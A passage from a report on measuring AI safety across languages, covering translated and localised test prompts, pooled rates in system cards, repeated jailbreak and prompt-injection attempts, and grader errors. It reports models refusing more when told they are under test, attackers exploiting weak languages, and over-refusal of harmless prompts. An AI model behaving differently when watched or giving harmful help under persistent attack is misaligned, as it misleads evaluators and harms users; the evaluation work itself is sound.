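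Localisation hardly changed Apertus v1.5's average unsafe response rate, but the rate rose from 11 to 39 percent in Hausa and from 4 to 17 percent in Amharic. These two results need confirmation because no native speaker of either language took part in the study's human check. The check covered 11 languages, 10 of them European, with one or two raters for each. Raters gave the prompts an average of 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness, but only 3.4 in Greek and 3.6 in French, so quality was uneven even in well-resourced languages.

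### Refusal signals in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues tested small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They considered automated graders unreliable in these languages, so they did not measure an unsafe response rate. Like Aziz and colleagues, they looked for the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts, but they derived the signal from English prompts alone.

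They then calculated how strong this signal was, as a percentage of its strength in English, when the same model read harmful and harmless prompts in an African language. For the corrected translations, it was below 10 percent in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Llama 3.1 in Swahili, at 27 percent.

Localisation made little difference. It changed the signal by no more than about 3 points, weakening it in ten of the 12 combinations and strengthening it in two. Oppong and colleagues also estimated the probability that a response would begin with a standard refusal phrase, which averaged 1.05 percent for translated prompts and 1.15 percent for localised ones.

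The paper concludes that the models understand harmful requests in these languages but do not connect them to refusal. The evidence for this is limited. The harmless prompts in the African languages came from different collections than the harmful ones, so part of the measured difference may reflect topic or style. The refusal estimate counts only certain wordings and misses other refusals, and the paper gives no English estimate for comparison. Native speakers also found that the models often produced repetitive or garbled text, especially in Amharic, which suggests poor comprehension.

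The comparison between translated and localised prompts is more reliable because both used the same harmless prompts as a baseline. It suggests that language matters much more than local details for these small models, but this may not hold for frontier models. Of the three studies, only ROK-FORTRESS tested closed frontier models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and it covered only Korean. It is still unknown whether localisation changes such models' unsafe response rates in a low-resource language.

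### A recommended mix

No single method can measure the language gap and also find harms specific to a country. A reasonable mix for each language is:

| Share of prompts | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Professional translations with the scenario unchanged | Measure the language gap on matched prompts |
| A quarter | Localised prompts, each tested in both languages and both settings | Separate the effect of setting from that of language |
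| A quarter | Prompts by native speakers, with English translations where possible | Find harms that the English set missed |

The share of each prompt type is a matter of judgement. An evaluator who mainly wants to compare languages could use more translations, while one preparing a model for release in a particular country could use more natively written prompts. Results for each type should be kept separate, because a combined rate would change with the mix of prompts.

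Translating native prompts into English also helps test whether adversarial prompts become less effective when translated. If prompts tuned in English work less well in Korean, and prompts tuned in Korean work less well in English, the cause is probably translation. If both sets work less well in Korean, the cause is more likely the model. ROK-FORTRESS could not make this comparison because its prompts were tuned on models whose safety training is mainly in English, and nobody tuned a matching set in Korean.

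Translated, localised and natively written test sets should each include both direct requests and adversarial prompts, with results reported separately for the two. In ROK-FORTRESS, the five open models would have looked safer in Korean with only one kind of prompt and less safe with only the other. The harmless counterparts of harmful prompts need to be translated or localised in the same way, so that extra caution is not mistaken for better safety.

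When professional translation is too expensive, native speakers can correct machine translations, as they did for Oppong and colleagues. Correcting a draft takes less time than translating from scratch, but awkward phrases from the draft may remain. Unreviewed machine translation is useful for finding languages that need a closer look, but it is a poor basis for a published unsafe response rate.

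### Translation checks to publish

Readers can't judge a language gap without knowing whether the prompts kept their meaning. For each language, an evaluator should publish:

- **Translators and reviewers.** The translation program or the translators' qualifications, the number of independent reviewers, and whether they are native speakers of the variety tested.
- **Preserved intent.** The share of prompts that still ask for the same harm, at about the same severity, according to a reviewer who reads both versions.
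- **Naturalness.** The share that a native speaker could plausibly have written, including the right level of formality.
- **Corrections and removals.** How many prompts reviewers changed or rejected, and why.
- **Local substitutions.** Which places and institutions replaced the originals, and whether they have a similar role and scale.
- **Harmless twins.** The share that reviewers agree are harmless. In the human check by Neuwinger and colleagues, raters agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones.

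Many evaluators, including Lee and colleagues, translate prompts back into English. This can reveal lost meaning, but it is not enough alone, because a good translator may turn an awkward sentence into fluent English without noticing the problem.

If a translated prompt fails the check for intent, the evaluator should remove it from both language sets. For example, if 14 of 200 prompts change meaning in Korean, the evaluator should calculate the English and Korean rates on the remaining 186. If the 14 were removed only from the Korean set, the two rates would be based on different requests. Publishing the gap both with and without the 14 would show how much of it came from translation.

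## What a developer's low unsafe rate does and does not show

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model and what it found. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives harmless response rates of 94.67 percent (± 0.73) in one configuration and 99.53 percent (± 0.08) in another. The same model therefore had unsafe response rates of 5.33 and 0.47 percent on the same test. Both rates combine results from seven languages. Anthropic released a newer version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

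### One model, two rates

The test covers 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. Each prompt is a single message in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese or Russian.

The 94.67 percent figure is for the model with no system prompt, accessed through the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. The 99.53 percent figure is for the model with the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. That prompt includes safety instructions. The table gives the results for five models as unsafe response rates.

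| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | Not offered there |

Fable 5.1's unsafe rate was 91 percent lower on claude.ai than through the API, while Opus 5's was only 60 percent lower. Fable 5.1 had the worst rate of the five models through the API but nearly matched the best on claude.ai. With this improvement, its over-refusal rate rose only from zero to 0.34 percent. Neither the API rate nor the claude.ai rate quite applies to another company's app, because that company writes its own system prompt and may leave out safety instructions.

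Anthropic attributes most of the difference between Fable 5.1's and Opus 5's unsafe rates through the API to prompts about illegal substances. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail. In one case it declined to give an injection dose, then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic counted many such responses as harmful even when they discouraged drug use, because it grades this test strictly to catch more kinds of failure. It does not report how many of the unsafe responses followed this pattern. If half did, a more lenient rule would lower Fable 5.1's API rate to about 2.7 percent.

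Both configurations also leave out the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, such as automated checks during a conversation and later monitoring. On the same prompts, users of the product would probably get harmful help less often than either figure suggests, but how much less is unknown. Filters can entirely determine a result, as they did for the two perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live*. Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter worked much better in English than in Thai or Italian.

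### What the cards report by language

Anthropic pools the seven languages in its unsafe response rates for Fable 5.1. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives separate rates for each language for four earlier models, measured with a similar single-message test.

| Model | English | Arabic | Chinese | French | Korean | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.13% | 0.36% | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.39% | 0.22% |
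| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.52% | 0.18% | 0.34% | 0.18% | 0.36% | 0.41% | 0.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.40% | 1.81% | 2.66% | 1.54% | 2.91% | 1.96% | 2.08% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00% | 1.21% | 1.61% | 1.00% | 1.64% | 1.05% | 1.61% |

Both Opus models did worst in English. Sonnet 4.5 did best in English and gave harmful help about twice as often in Korean as in English, but even that gap is only 1.5 percentage points. The MultiJail repeat likewise found almost no difference between high- and low-resource languages for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

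Opus 4.6 also declined 1.09 percent of harmless prompts in Arabic and 1.06 percent in Hindi, compared with 0.37 percent in English. Its low unsafe rates in Arabic and Hindi may therefore come partly from general caution, as seemed true of closed models in Korean. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because in Russian the model declined harmless prompts about as rarely as in English, yet its unsafe response rate was less than half the English rate.

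OpenAI gives less information about languages. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main safety and jailbreak tests without mentioning languages, and sorts their prompts by type of harm. OpenAI does explain how it chose difficult prompts and how it counts repeated attacks, both of which affect what its rates mean.

### What a pooled rate can hide

Suppose a model has an unsafe response rate of 0.3 percent in six languages and 4 percent in a seventh. With equal numbers of prompts, the pooled rate is

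(6 × 0.3 + 4) ÷ 7 = 0.83 percent

The developer could truthfully report that over 99 percent of responses were harmless. Yet more than two thirds of the unsafe responses would be in one language, whose speakers would get harmful help 13 times as often as everyone else.

A pooled rate limits how high the rate in the worst language can be. If every language has the same number of prompts, which fits the averages for Opus 4.6, the rate in any one of seven languages is at most seven times the pooled rate. For Fable 5.1 that limit is about 3.3 percent on claude.ai, which is reassuring, but about 37 percent through the API, which is too high to be. The worst language's rate is likely to be well below the limit, since for the four models in the February table it was never more than about two and a half times the model's pooled rate.

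A low overall rate can coexist with a high rate for one type of harm in one language. Sixteen policy areas in seven languages make 112 combinations. If every combination had the same number of prompts and one contained all of Fable 5.1's unsafe responses on claude.ai, the unsafe rate in that combination would be 53 percent.

A developer could defend pooling on the grounds that separate rates rest on fewer prompts and are noisier, and that the February table showed small differences. That defence is fair for the seven languages in the table, which all have a fair amount of training text, but the table provides little evidence about other languages. Haiku 4.5 had a harmless response rate above 98 percent in all seven, but in Akinode and colleagues' test it refused far fewer harmful prompts in Yoruba than in English. Anthropic's test could not have revealed that problem, whatever its cause.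 A developer that has already run a test in seven languages can also publish seven rates, with their margins of error, with little extra work.

### Prompts that are too easy

A model can also look equally safe in every language because nearly all the prompts are easy for it to refuse. Suppose that for every prompt, the odds of an unsafe response (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) are twice as high in language B as in English. The difference between the two languages' unsafe response rates then depends on how hard the prompts are to refuse.

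| Unsafe response rate in English | In language B | Language gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 20% | 33% | 13 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 95% | 97% | 2 points |

The weakness in language B is the same in every row. In the first row, it adds one unsafe response per thousand prompts, which most evaluators would attribute to chance. It is also hard to see in the last row, where almost every prompt gets an unsafe response in both languages.

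In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic acknowledged that its standard prompts had become saturated: recent models scored so close to perfect that the test could reveal little. Anthropic kept the prompts because they still show when a new model has become clearly worse. That is a good reason to keep an easy test, but a high score on it doesn't prove that a model is equally safe in every language.

Anthropic also tested prompts meant to be harder. It generated 5,000 harmful requests in each of 14 policy areas and made their intent less explicit. It ran them only in English, so they can't show a language gap. They were also barely harder than the standard English prompts. Opus 4.6 had an unsafe response rate of 0.82 percent, slightly below its 0.89 percent on the standard English prompts, and the other three models' rates rose by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Anthropic reports a small increase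 for Opus 4.6 because it compares the new rate with the standard rate for all seven languages combined.

The test seems to have become harder or its grading stricter since then. In February the four models had overall unsafe response rates between 0.3 and 2.1 percent, while the five in the Fable 5.1 card range from 2.9 to 5.3 percent through the API. The two sets of results share no models, so a reader can't tell how much of the rise comes from changes to the test and how much from the models. If the test did change, differences between languages should now be easier to detect, so the missing per-language rates would be more useful than before.

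OpenAI dealt with the same saturation by building a test from difficult real conversations, focusing on cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Selecting prompts this way leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, but it also favours a new model over the older ones whose weak responses were used to select the prompts. OpenAI describes this bias in its jailbreak tests, where attacker models had designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models.

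Selecting prompts by past failure could distort a language gap in the same way. If a developer collected failures mainly from English conversations and translated them, the English unsafe rate would be high partly because most of the prompts had already failed in English, and the model could look safer in other languages than it is. A fair comparison would collect failures in each language separately and test every prompt in every language.

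### Longer conversations and agents

The single-message test can't show whether a model keeps refusing as a conversation continues. To test this, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. The appropriate response rate is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. These are the results for Fable 5.1 in three areas.

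| Area | Single message: API | Single message: claude.ai | Conversation: API | Conversation: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 100% | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 99.98% | 84% | 100% |
| Election integrity | 99.67% | 100% | 90% | 88% |

The contrast is greatest for suicide and self-harm. Through the API, the model gave harmless responses to more than 99 percent of single messages but behaved appropriately in only 60 percent (± 14) of conversations.

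That does not mean that 40 percent of the conversations contained harmful help, because each area has its own grading rules, which can cover more than that. For instance, Anthropic's experts criticised the model for sometimes implying, in responses that discouraged self-harm, that self-harm works as a way of coping. A conversation also gives the model many chances to fail. If each of ten replies had an independent 95 percent chance of being appropriate, all ten would be appropriate in only about 60 percent of conversations.

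Anthropic's consumer product did much better, at 94 percent (± 7), after the company changed the system prompt to address weaknesses its experts had found. Anthropic also urges companies that use the API to add comparable safeguards. But the system prompt did not measurably improve the election integrity score, which was 90 percent without it and 88 percent with it, a difference within the margin of error.

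Anthropic says that its single-message results include all the tested languages, but it does not say which languages its conversation results cover. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether a person in distress who writes in Hindi would fare better or worse than the 60 percent result suggests. In independent tests by Marx and Dunaiski, longer adversarial conversations worked far better than single translated prompts in isiXhosa and isiZulu as well as in English, which suggests that the gap between short and long tests is not confined to English.

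A chat test also leaves out requests to agents, which act by running code or operating a computer. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5 percent of harmful coding requests and 87.5 percent of harmful tasks on a computer. Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. These are refusal rates on different prompts, so they are not directly comparable with 94.67 percent, but a developer's rate for chat is clearly a poor substitute for testing agents.

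### Test prompts and real requests

An overall rate depends on the mix of prompts in the test, which is unlikely to match what users send. Through the API, Fable 5.1's unsafe response rate on single messages was 4.31 percent for disordered eating, 0.70 percent for suicide and self-harm, and 0.10 percent for child safety. The average is 1.7 percent if the three areas have equal weight. The same model would average 3.6 percent if 80 percent of users' requests were about disordered eating, 15 percent about suicide and self-harm, and 5 percent about child safety.

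The mix of requests probably varies between countries too, so two languages could have identical unsafe response rates in every area and still differ in how often their speakers receive harmful help. A weakness in one area can also persist from one model to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which it also released in September, had an unsafe response rate of 4.36 percent on disordered eating through the API.

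Developers have an advantage over outside researchers because they can see what people ask their models. Anthropic based its 300 harmful election prompts on patterns in real use, and OpenAI takes its difficult prompts from real conversations and continues to monitor the same categories after launch. Drawing on real use makes the prompts more realistic, but neither company presents the scores as rates for ordinary use. To estimate such a rate, a developer would have to draw a random sample of harmful requests in each language, grade the responses and publish the results. It would also have to find harmful requests reliably in every language, but automated tools may miss more of them in some languages than in others.

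### Repeated tries

A published rate usually describes one attempt, but a person who gets a refusal can try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of drawing harmful help and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.5 percent chance of producing an unsafe response, the chance of getting at least one is 5 percent after 10 attempts, 39 percent after 100 and 92 percent after 500. A model whose unsafe response rate looks negligible for one request may therefore offer little protection against a persistent person or a program that sends requests automatically.

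The weakest assumption in this calculation is that attempts are independent. If a model always helps with one prompt in 200 and never with the others, its rate is also 0.5 percent, but repeating a refused prompt only gets another refusal. Real models fall between these cases, since Larsen found that some prompts get different responses on different attempts and most do not. Rewording a request or changing its language may give the user a new chance of success, so assuming independence is safer when estimating the risk from a determined attacker.

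Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads, show how much the number of attempts matters. Anthropic reports that an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 83.2 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.1 percent against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0 percent against Opus 5.5. If the attempts were independent, the 7.1 percent would correspond to a success rate of about 0.5 percent per attempt.

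Pooling makes the risk from repeated tries harder to judge. In the earlier example, the pooled rate of 0.83 percent implies an 8 percent chance of at least one unsafe response in ten independent tries. Someone who knew which language was weak and used only that one would have a 34 percent chance.

Developers have a strong answer to this objection. Persistent attackers face filters and monitoring as well as the model, and repeated harmful requests give those safeguards more chances to detect them. Some of the developers' tests also account for persistence. OpenAI counts GPT-6 Astra as successful in its multi-turn jailbreak test only if the model avoids unsafe help in all *n* attacks. Anthropic gives an automated attacker 400 calls to the model in a cybersecurity test. It also hired Trajectory Labs, whose testers made more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 over about 74 hours with its safeguards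 in place. They never got a working exploit from that model alone, but in four sessions they got one by combining its output with a less capable model's work.

These tests are better evidence about attackers than any single-attempt rate, at least for cybersecurity. But the companies' accounts of them do not mention languages, and an attacker can choose the language in which the model or its filters work worst. The single-attempt rate is still the relevant one for an ordinary user who asks once and accepts the answer.

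### Telling a model that it is being tested

All these tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way under test as in use. Garg, Mitra and colleagues examined this assumption in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and English in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (October 2026). They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each language. Before each prompt, they placed a sentence telling the model it was a helpful assistant, either alone or with one of four notes in the prompt's language. The table shows how much each note raised the refusal rate, averaged over all models and languages.

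| Note added | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs responses to improve its service | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| An AI safety team reviews the logged responses | +7.1 points | +1.8 points |
| A machine-style tag marks the conversation as a safety test | +9.0 points | +3.0 points |
| A plain statement that this is a scored safety test | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |

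The study counts any response without substantive help as a refusal, even if it offers a safe alternative. Its figures for harmful prompts are therefore closer to harmless response rates than to strict refusal rates.

The plain statement raised refusals of harmful prompts in every model and language. The average increase was 14.4 points in the five Indic languages and 10.6 in English, which brought the Indic languages level with English. Without the statement, refusals in the Indic languages must therefore have been about 4 points lower than in English. An evaluator who told these models about the test would have missed this gap.

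Part of the change was indiscriminate, because refusals of harmless prompts rose by 4.5 points in the Indic languages, from 6.9 to 11.3 percent, but by only 1.1 points in English. The pattern also varied by model. Gemma 3's refusals of harmful prompts rose less in every Indic language than in English, and least in Telugu and Kannada, where it already refused more than 90 percent of them and had little room to refuse more.

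A developer could object that its test prompts carry no such notice. Garg and colleagues told the models about the test and did not measure whether they would recognise one on their own. A note about a scored safety test may also simply act as an instruction to be careful, like the safety instructions in a system prompt. The two notes about logging differ only in whether a safety team reviews the responses, and this difference raised refusals by 4.6 points, which fits either explanation. Garg and colleagues also cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who found that models' stated awareness of a test had little effect on their behaviour.

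The four models have between 24 and 72 billion parameters, and Garg and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode in the two that had one, so the effect may be larger or smaller in frontier models. OpenAI does list awareness of being tested among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. A developer could measure the effect on its own model by running its multilingual prompts with and without a notice, and by comparing blunt test prompts with harmful requests from real conversations in the same language. If the two sets ask for equally serious help but the unsafe response rate is higher on the real requests, the model may be treating the blunt prompts as a test.

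## Who or what grades the responses

Two graders can find different gaps between languages in the same responses. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to separately grade the same 3,150 responses from a small Llama model to the MultiJail prompts, 315 in each of ten languages. In English, GPT-4o graded 9 responses as unsafe and Haiku graded 8 as unsafe. In Korean, the counts were 34 for GPT-4o and 49 for Haiku. The unsafe response rate was therefore higher in Korean than in English by about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o as the grader and 13 with Haiku.

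The researchers also compared GPT-4o's labels with people's on 300 responses from other models. People labelled 136 responses unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe, which the paper describes as closely consistent. But the paper gives only these totals, so the two could have disagreed on anywhere from 14 to 286 responses.

Evaluators mostly choose among four kinds of grader.

| Grader | Main advantage | Typical failures |
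|---|---|---|
| Native-speaking annotators | They understand idiom, hints and local law | They disagree on borderline responses, and may be stricter in one language than another |
| A general model | It can apply a detailed rule to thousands of responses | It accepts a warning followed by harmful help, is less accurate in some languages, and may refuse to grade |
| A small safety classifier | It is cheap enough to run on everything | It misses harm or flags harmless text in languages it handles poorly, and may cut off long responses |
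| Translation into English, then an English grader | One grader and one rule cover every language | The translation may soften harmful content or make nonsense readable |

### Sensitivity, specificity and false gaps

A grader's sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it labels safe. Measured against human labels, the second automated grader in Abdelnasser and colleagues' Arabic study had a sensitivity of 7 percent.

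The measured unsafe response rate combines the harm that the grader catches with its false alarms:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a model's true rate is 1 percent in English and in language B, and the grader's sensitivity is 80 percent in both. Its specificity is 98 percent in English but 95 percent in language B. For 10,000 responses in each language, the results would be:

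| | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 100 | 100 |
| Unsafe and labelled unsafe | 80 | 80 |
| Safe but labelled unsafe | 198 | 495 |
| **Measured rate** | 2.8% | 5.8% |

The model is equally safe in both languages, but the test shows a 3-point gap. Most responses labelled unsafe are false alarms, because safe responses outnumber unsafe ones 99 to 1.

Grader error can also hide a real gap. If the true rates were 5 percent in English and 10 percent in language B, and the grader caught 80 percent of unsafe responses in English but only 40 percent in language B, both measured rates would be 4 percent, assuming no false alarms.

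An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate, as epidemiologists do when a medical test is imperfect:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For language B, this gives (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 ÷ 0.75, or 1 percent.

The correction becomes unstable if sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. Such a grader barely distinguishes unsafe responses from safe ones, and the correction then divides by a number near zero, which magnifies small errors. It is also unstable when the measured rate is close to the false-alarm rate, as it usually is for a model that rarely gives harmful help. In language B, a specificity of 96 percent instead of 95 would raise the corrected rate from 1.0 to 2.3 percent, while 94 percent would make it −0.3 percent, which is impossible. Checking 200 safe responses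 would estimate specificity only to within about 3 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish these cases.

### People and a model grade ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) compared a model's grades with human labels in ten languages. Singapore's AI safety institute led the exercise, joined by government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, and some were harmless. A third model, which the report does not name, graded the responses, and people then labelled them too.

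The table shows how often the model grader and the human graders disagreed.

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Jailbreaking prompts produced the most disagreements in every non-English language tested on them, while privacy prompts produced the most in English. The Cantonese and Farsi tests left out the jailbreaking prompts, so their disagreement figures are probably lower than they would have been with the full set.

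These percentages seem to include disagreements about whether a response was a refusal as well as whether it was acceptable. The French team reports 97 percent agreement on acceptability, which would be hard to reconcile with 8.3 percent disagreement if that figure covered only acceptability. To judge how far to trust an unsafe response rate, an evaluator needs the errors on the acceptability label alone.

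The Japanese team published enough detail to calculate them for 800 responses. In the next table, "unsafe" stands for the exercise's label "unacceptable".

| Japanese responses | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses graded | 400 | 400 |
| Unsafe according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of those, labelled unsafe by the grader | 41 | 11 |
| Safe according to people but unsafe according to the grader | 0 | 0 |
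| **Agreement on safe or unsafe** | 90% | 95% |
| **Sensitivity** | 51% | 37% |
| **Unsafe rate from the grader** | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| **Unsafe rate from people** | 20.3% | 7.5% |

The grader missed more than half of the unsafe responses, which is a serious fault in a screening tool, though it never flagged a safe response as unsafe and the team considered it promising for screening. Used alone, it would have halved one model's measured unsafe rate and cut the other's by almost two thirds.

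A grader's error rates on one model's responses may not apply to another's. Correcting Model 2's unsafe response rate with the sensitivity measured on Model 1 would give 5.4 percent, still well below the 7.5 percent that human graders found.

Even these figures may overstate the grader's reliability. The Japanese annotators could see its verdicts and which model had written each response, and people who see a label tend to agree with it. The team recommends hiding both in future.

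The grader's most common error was accepting responses that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The grader accepted the response because it was factual and contained a warning, while the human annotator rejected it because its tone and detail encouraged the test. In most of the 21 cases where a model's English response was acceptable but its Farsi response was not, the Farsi response was generally safe but included an unsafe detail that the grader missed.

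The grader also made language-specific mistakes. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, but the grader missed them unless the refusal came at the start of the response. It labelled a Kiswahili response as not a refusal even though it opened with "Sorry, I can't". It also judged a story about a man defending his town with illegal ammunition differently when the response was in English with a Western name than when it was in Farsi with an Afghan name.

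Human graders were also inconsistent. Four Korean reviewers disagreed considerably on several responses, and some changed their minds on a second reading. French and English annotators read similar answers about disabling copyright enforcement, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. A disagreement like this would appear in the results as a gap between the two languages. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 percent of the mismatches between English and non-English labels to real differences in the responses, so up to 20 percent may come from the annotators.

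Local law affects human labels as well. The Cantonese prompts were written for Hong Kong, but the team labelled the responses under Canadian law. Some requests for copyrighted text therefore no longer counted as harmful, including one for T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright had expired.

Annotators also need to read languages other than the prompt's, because a model may answer in a different one. One of the models answered over 75 percent of the Telugu prompts in English, so a grader's accuracy on Telugu prompts may mostly reflect how well it grades English responses.

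### How model graders vary

Reported agreement between model graders and people varies widely, even within one language. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found a kappa of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi, using two labels, safe and unsafe. *IndicSafe*, which used four labels, found an average kappa of about 0.64.

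Agreement between people and models is often lower for general answer quality. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a comparison in which people and a model scored answers one at a time, and their agreement averaged only 0.31 on a similar measure. It was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. How hard a language is to grade can therefore depend on what the grader is asked to judge.

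The language of the grading instructions can also change the scores. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, an undated test from Mozilla.ai, three automated graders scored answers to questions about asylum twice, once with a policy in English and once with the same policy in Farsi. One grader, Glider, gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale for 36 to 53 percent of answers. Another, GPT-5-nano, changed its pass-or-fail verdict for 10 to 21 percent, though some of those changes may be random.

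A third grader, FlowJudge, almost never changed its score by that much. But it gave nearly every answer a high score, so its consistency is weak evidence that it grades well. Relative to the study's single human annotator, it was also more lenient towards Farsi answers than English ones. The policy concerned the quality of advice to refugees, so results for harmful requests could differ. Even so, an evaluator should keep the grading instructions in one language, or test whether changing the language affects the labels.

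### Small classifiers and translation into English

A small safety classifier is a model trained only to label text safe or unsafe. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on prompts in ten African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss unsafe prompts, while the others more often flagged safe ones. This part of the study did not test responses, but if the classifiers behave the same way on them, switching classifiers could turn a low measured unsafe response rate into a high one.

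A grader can also misjudge a response that is too long for it to read in full. A small multilingual model that detects refusals could read only 512 tokens, and Azime and colleagues suggest that truncation partly explains why it found so few refusals in African languages. A classifier with the same limit might read an opening warning but miss the harmful instructions after it.

Training a refusal detector on the right languages helps. Azime and colleagues built one that scored above 90 on a 100-point accuracy measure, while the older detector scored below 70. But the new detector's training and test data came from the same process, with refusals written by one model, so it may do worse on the more varied refusals of other models.

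Translating responses into English avoids the need for a grader in every language. It also lets a weapons expert who reads only English assess how dangerous a response is. But translation errors can cause grading errors, so evaluators need to measure sensitivity and specificity for translation and grading together.

There is little direct evidence on this method, but two cases from the joint exercise show what can go wrong. In one, a user asked in Telugu whether a named man was someone's biological parent, and the model gave a reply that the annotator found incomprehensible. The annotator's estimated English translation is much more readable and describes the man as a famous film star. A grader who saw only the English could record invented claims about a real person instead of a failure to understand.

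In the other case, an English prompt about forging handwriting became a Malay prompt about copying it. If translating a response into English caused the same change, a guide to forgery could look like a handwriting lesson. An evaluator who uses translation should therefore have a native speaker compare some of the translations with the originals.

### Choosing graders for ROK-FORTRESS

For ROK-FORTRESS, Lee and colleagues tested 24 grader configurations (models with and without extra reasoning) against human answers to 1,489 yes-or-no questions about harmful details in responses to 97 tasks. Two people answered each question, and they agreed on 94 percent of the questions.

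Lee and colleagues compared the graders by F1, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of items labelled harmful that really are harmful).

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and sensitivity are both high. The grader in the Japanese test had perfect precision but low sensitivity, so its F1 was 0.67 for Model 1 and 0.54 for Model 2, even though it agreed with people 90 and 95 percent of the time.

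They then tried all 2,024 possible panels of three configurations, which decided each label by majority vote. A different panel ranked first for each version of the prompts.

| Version of the prompts | Best panel | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English, original | Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, o4-mini | 0.882 |
| Korean, translated | K-EXAONE, Kanana 2, o4-mini | 0.810 |
| English, localised to Korea | HyperCLOVA X, Kimi K2, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.852 |
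| Korean, localised | GPT-5.2, HyperCLOVA X, Solar Open | 0.855 |

The panel that scored best on the original English prompts fell from 0.882 there to 0.754 on localised Korean. Another panel reached 0.855 on the same Korean responses, so the drop was not simply because they were harder to grade. An evaluator who chose graders using English responses alone would have picked a much weaker panel for Korean.

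Lee and colleagues instead used HyperCLOVA X, o4-mini and Kimi K2 for every version. This panel's F1 ranged from 0.783 to 0.864, so it was less accurate than the best panel for English but more consistent.

All these scores are probably somewhat too high, because Lee and colleagues chose the panels and scored them on the same tasks. Part of the lead of the best of the 2,024 panels will be due to luck. The localised Korean result also rests on few tasks. Lee and colleagues report about 97 tasks for each version, but their total of 266 combinations of task and version implies that only 36 had a localised Korean version. It would be fairer to choose the panel on one set of responses and measure its accuracy on another.

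Grader error does not seem to explain why models gave less harmful detail in Korean. When Lee and colleagues used human labels for the five models in this check, all five had lower risk scores in Korean, although the difference was statistically significant for only two.

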